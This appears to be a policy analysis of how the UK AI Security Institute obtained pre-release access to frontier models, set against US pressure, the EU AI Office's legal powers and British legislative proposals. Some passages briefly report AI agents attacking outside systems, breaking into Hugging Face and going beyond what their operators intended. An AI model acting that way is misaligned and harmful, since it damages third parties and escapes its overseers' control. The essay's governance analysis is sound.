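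*The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) points out that a company has to fit testing into its launch schedule, spend staff time on discussions with the testers, and protect its trade secrets. Each additional institute that wants to test the same model adds to this burden. The company may also get findings it doesn't like. Leaks are a real worry, though perhaps a smaller one than developers suggest. According to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), Geoffrey Irving, whom it describes as a former chief scientist of AISI, told the Guardian that the companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, such a country would have little need to steal them through AISI.

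Without a legal duty, a company that refuses testing risks only political consequences: bad press, an annoyed minister, or a greater chance of strict legislation. In 2024 a House of Commons committee tried to increase that pressure. UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance* reported that the MPs wanted the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models for testing before release. Companies may also share models in the hope of preventing a law. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) describes voluntary testing as part of an attempt to avoid strict British and American rules.

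Better tests are more useful to the company because they find more faults. They can also be more of a burden, because they take longer and may uncover something the company doesn't want reported in the press.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that refusing AISI will cost it £10 million. The expected cost of refusing is then £2 million. The table combines this with other invented figures, all in millions of pounds.

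| Situation | Benefit (*B*) | Cost of refusing (*R*) | Cost of being tested (*C*) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak institute | 1 | 2 | 4 | Refuse (3 is less than 4) |
| Strong institute | 5 | 2 | 5 | Grant (7 is more than 5) |
| Strong institute, but another tester already finds most of the same faults | 1 | 2 | 5 | Refuse (3 is less than 5) |
| Strong institute, but the home government objects | 5 | 2 | 5, plus 50 for defying it | Refuse (7 is less than 55) |

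The stronger institute gets access here because the benefit rises by £4 million and the cost by only £1 million. If deeper testing had delayed an important launch and raised the cost to £9 million, the developer would have refused the stronger institute too. The third row shows that even excellent tests from AISI are worth little to a developer that can get the same advice from its own staff, METR, Irregular or the US centre.

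A home government can change a developer's decision without giving an order. After the US Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026, a developer might have seen a 10% chance that ignoring a polite request from Washington would cost it £500 million, which gives the expected cost of £50 million in the last row. To outweigh that cost, AISI's tests would have to become more than ten times as valuable to the developer, which no plausible improvement in software or staff would achieve.

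### The case that AISI earned its access

Narayan, the AI minister, comes closest to arguing that AISI's ability won it access. In May 2026 he told MPs that AISI was "one of the only labs in the world" to have had early dealings with developers, according to Westminster Brief. In an April answer that Parallel Parliament reproduces, he described how the companies benefit from AISI assessing their safeguards and suggesting improvements.

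According to Whittaker's summary, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported on 6 October 2025 that findings from AISI and the US centre had led them to fix weaknesses in their safeguards. A company that gets useful security work from a government institute has a good reason to keep working with it.

The kind of access that developers gave also fits this view. They began to supply models with safeguards off and records of models' reasoning as AISI became able to use them. Both are of little use to a tester who can only run question-and-answer tests. In April 2026, when some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos Preview could do, AISI could also offer a credible outside test, which the company could not produce for itself and an institute with poor tests could not have provided.

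However, the 2025 statements are weaker evidence than they look. Both companies had an interest in appearing cooperative, and both credited the US centre as well as AISI. Even if every fix was valuable, the companies may have agreed to the testing for another reason and found it useful only afterwards.

The timing also complicates the case that capability improved AISI's bargaining position. Leading companies promised to cooperate on testing in November 2023, when AISI had hardly any tests to offer, so its ability can't have won that promise. Its ability may have helped get companies to keep the promise. Anthropic and OpenAI are first known to have given AISI unreleased models between June and September 2024, after it had hired more than 30 researchers and published Inspect. But OpenAI gave its model to both AISI and the US centre, within weeks of signing an agreement with the US centre.

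In July 2026, agents in AISI's care attacked outsiders on the internet, yet OpenAI still let AISI test GPT-6 Astra with its cyber classifiers off. If access depended closely on competence, one would expect developers to have pulled back after the attack. Perhaps one failure did not outweigh nearly three years of good work. OpenAI was also in no position to be strict, because its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that July.

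### The case that interest and nationality decide

RUSI gives the best account of the opposing view. It argues that a small group of people now decide, on national security grounds, who may use frontier models, and that this excludes "all countries other than the US". MPs on the House of Commons science committee drew a similar lesson from the American restrictions, warning in July 2026 that British scientists could lose access to key technologies "at a whim", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026).

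The US centre did not have to prove its ability before developers agreed to work with it. It was less than a year old when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it in August 2024. Haven wrote that the centre still had to hire experts and that its parent agency was reportedly short of money. Sam Altman of OpenAI had publicly supported pre-release testing by this centre in particular. Two years later, the centre had about an eighth of AISI's budget, but the White House reportedly told developers to let the US government test new models before AISI did.

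This comparison has a weakness, because a budget is a poor measure of what a government can do. American officials can call on other agencies and on secret intelligence, so the US government may be better at testing than its centre's budget suggests. But nobody reported that the White House asked for first review because the government's tests were better.

In the first days of September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without showing it to AISI, while OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release. AISI had the same staff, software and tests in both cases, so its ability cannot explain the difference. RUSI had pointed to a possible reason in June. The US government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models, and a company in that position has little leverage to refuse what Washington wants. However, it is not certain that the White House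 was behind the decision on Mythos 5.1.

Nationality doesn't settle everything, though, because foreign testers haven't all done equally badly. AISI was able to test Mythos 5 months before the EU's ENISA. ENISA is not a specialist AI testing institute, and Britain has closer intelligence ties with the United States than the EU does, so the gap may not be entirely due to AISI's skill. But it suggests that when a company is free to choose between foreign testers, it chooses partly on how useful they are.

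### A better tester with no more rights

A third view is that capability improved what AISI can do with a model once it has one, but gave it no greater right to obtain one. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee takes a similar view. In its November 2026 report, the committee praises AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise and credits voluntary cooperation with making its work possible, but warns that such cooperation does not guarantee access before release.

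The committee adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when public and company assessments of safety differ. AISI and OpenAI did differ over how GPT-6 Astra behaves. AISI's tests allowed it to discover this and tell the public, but no law required OpenAI to act.

This view fits the record better than the other two. A developer could lawfully turn AISI away in November 2023 and still can in December 2026. Meanwhile, AISI has gone from questioning models in a chat to running them for 15 hours against a simulated company.

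An institute without a legal right to access can still be hard for developers to refuse, and AISI is probably harder to refuse than it used to be. When a well-known tester is missing from a major launch, journalists ask why, as they did with Mythos 5.1. Greater capability seems to have tipped close decisions toward cooperation and increased the access that developers then gave, but they could still refuse.

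### What else changed between 2023 and 2026

Nobody can rerun these three years with a weaker AISI, and other causes pushed in the same direction.

The American agreements of 2024 are the most obvious explanation, other than capability, for some of AISI's access from late 2024. Once a company has prepared a model for one government's testers, letting in a second group takes less work, particularly when the two institutes plan to test together. Some of AISI's access may therefore have been a by-product of the US centre's.

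Models also became more capable, which would have made testing more valuable to developers even if AISI's tests had stayed the same. A developer has little to gain from a government hacking test of a chatbot that writes poor code, but much more to gain when its model can take over a company network, because it could face serious blame if something goes wrong.

Public concern made it harder for developers to refuse testers. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament on 7 September about several incidents that summer in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. In late November an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits and pensions, disabled some of its online services. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools, according to Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026).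 When he then called for independent experts to monitor developers, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quickly endorsed the idea that humans must stay in control and said that it "needs real mechanisms behind it". After saying that, he would have found it embarrassing to turn away Britain's testers the following month.

Diplomacy seems to have ended the interruption of September and October 2026. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reported talks that ran from a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland to the UN General Assembly in New York. AISI finished repairing its test environment during those weeks, but no report gives that as the reason the Americans changed their minds.

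AISI's ability may still have helped the lobbyists. Narayan was asking Washington to let in an institute that had assessed Kimi K3 with the US centre that July and shared its results. If the institute had had nothing to offer, the minister would have had to ask for a favour. Outsiders cannot tell how much this mattered to the White House.

### The European AI Office has the right that AISI lacks

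By contrast, the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers over developers under the EU's AI Act. RUSI contrasts these powers with the American preview scheme because the EU has published the rules the Office acts on, while the US threshold is classified.

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from the company behind a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or if the Office wants to investigate a serious risk at European level. The Office can request access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. If the company fails to give this access, Article 101 lets the Commission fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

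The power to fine has applied since 2 August 2026. It makes refusal far more expensive than any threat from AISI could, but four months is too short to judge how well it works.

Under the Act, the right covers only models that developers put on the European market, so the Office has no general right to inspect whatever an American company is building. The right also doesn't specify what good access is. RUSI notes that the EU's code of practice for these models asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining it. A developer could open an API but leave its filters on, and the Office would have to argue about whether that access was appropriate while the model was already in use.

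A body with the right to test but without the skill would have the opposite problem to AISI's. It could compel a developer to provide API access and then underestimate what the model can do. That mistake would do more damage coming from a regulator, because companies could present the low score as official clearance.

Article 92 lets the AI Office bring in independent experts to carry out evaluations, which would be a quick way to get skills that AISI spent three years building. The Office could also use Inspect for free. But its own staff would still have to choose the contractor, decide which question the test should answer and recognise a bad result. The best evaluators also work for the companies they would be examining. METR and Irregular, for example, both test frontier models with developers' cooperation, and an evaluator in that position would have to consider its other clients before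 helping to build a case for a fine.

RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. This fits the bargaining model, since a fault shown to AISI may lead to a fix and an awkward publication, while the AI Office may penalise the developer for it. The law therefore makes it riskier for developers both to refuse testing and to accept it. The Office can still use the law to get an API key, but a developer's engineers are unlikely to volunteer much else.

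### Proposals to give AISI access by law

British politicians have discussed a legal right of access to models for most of AISI's existence. In 2024 the House of Commons science committee worried that the institute might struggle to get unreleased models without the power to compel access, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. The Labour government elected that July agreed that AI needed its own legislation. It promised to consult on binding rules for developers of the most powerful models and to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

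The government said it aimed to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers. A law that put AISI on a statutory footing while keeping that work voluntary would protect the institute from abolition by a minister, but developers could still refuse to work with it.

The government then became less keen on legislation. When a parliamentarian asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister replied that existing expert regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Narayan stated the same principle to Parliament in April 2026. The principle works reasonably well for a medical chatbot, which a health regulator can examine when hospitals start to use it, but it does not help with an unreleased model, which has no point of use yet. Narayan's September 2026 update announced no frontier AI bill.

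He sounded firmer on 12 October, when he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told ITPro that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*).

A week later, the government did propose a new power when, on 19 October, it tabled an amendment on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as energy and health. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the aim was to find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent a repeat, with consultation and detailed regulations to follow. In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones had already proposed an amendment,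 published by UK Parliament, that would have added "an AI product or service" to one of the bill's definitions, to test whether the bill covered AI models.

Commentators disagree about how far the government's clause goes. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require them to test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. She argues that the clause could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for instance, an energy company used its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. He reports that when the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would catch, the minister said he might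 have to write to her.

Smith thinks Parliament has had too little time to examine the clause, while Miller, who works at the company HelmGuard, wants businesses to monitor their AI agents more closely. Miller's description fits better with the government's stated aim of learning from incidents. But on either reading, the clause would be a poor substitute for AISI's early access, because incidents happen only after a model is in use, and nobody can be a critical supplier of a model that no essential service has bought.

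The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has made the most ambitious proposal. It wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*). The regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause risky training, and delay or ban a release. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and ministers would decide which risks society should accept.

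Burnham has so far put more emphasis on an international agreement. He wants countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and one of its four principles is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing risks, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. An enforceable agreement signed by the United States would do more for AISI than a British statute could. However, Butcher notes that President Trump has argued American developers should largely police themselves.

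### Would compulsion cost AISI more than it gained?

If developers had a legal duty to give AISI access, AISI might lose the goodwill it has now. Developers give it versions with safeguards off, early checkpoints and conversations with engineers, and a law could hardly specify all of these in advance. A company might then provide only what the statute required, through its lawyers. The reluctance towards the AI Office that RUSI describes suggests the risk is serious.

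The committee wants to keep AISI separate from the regulator so that companies can still talk to AISI as a research partner. That would help, but perhaps less than the committee hopes. If AISI's evidence can persuade the regulator to delay a launch, a developer will be careful about what it tells AISI, even if the two bodies are separate. A narrower law that required companies to let AISI test models before release, without changing who makes release decisions, might do less harm. Companies would have less to fear from the results, and AISI could keep asking for everything else on a voluntary basis.

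Some of the companies' present goodwill may also depend on the threat of a law. If Hersey is right about their motives, they cooperate partly to show that legislation is unnecessary, and they would lose that motive once it passed. But ministers have been threatening to legislate since 2024 without doing so, and the threat must weaken each year.

The other objection is that Britain can't bind companies abroad, where most of the leading developers are based. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of Datactic, suggested to ITPro that Britain should make transparency a condition of operating in the country. The EU reaches American companies this way, by setting conditions on access to its market. This works only as long as the market is worth more to a company than the trouble of complying, and Britain's market is smaller than the EU's.

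A company could respond by releasing its models late in Britain, or not at all. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. She takes this as evidence that regulation already slows British access, but Britain had no law on testing frontier models that could have caused the delays. At most, the figures suggest that the EU's stricter rules account for its extra 4 percentage points, and other differences between the two markets might explain some of that gap. Delay would still hurt British companies and public bodies, which want to use the newest models to find holes in their own security.

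A British statute would be weakest against an American veto, because a company that receives contradictory orders from two governments will usually obey the one that can shut it down. In the invented example, suppose a new law raised the expected cost of refusing AISI from £2 million to £30 million. In ordinary circumstances, even the weak institute would then get the model, since agreeing would be worth £31 million to the company and cost it £4 million. If the White House were opposed, even the strong institute would be refused, since agreeing would be worth £35 million and cost £55 million.

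The law might nonetheless make Washington slower to object. At present an American official can ask a company to keep a model from AISI, and the company loses almost nothing by agreeing. If agreeing meant breaking British law or leaving the British market, the company would have a reason to argue. RUSI similarly thinks shared standards for access would not remove government pressure but would give companies more political weight to resist it. Microsoft set a partial precedent when it promised its European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. But Microsoft was protecting paying business, and AISI's tests bring in no revenue, so a company would probably fight less hard for them.
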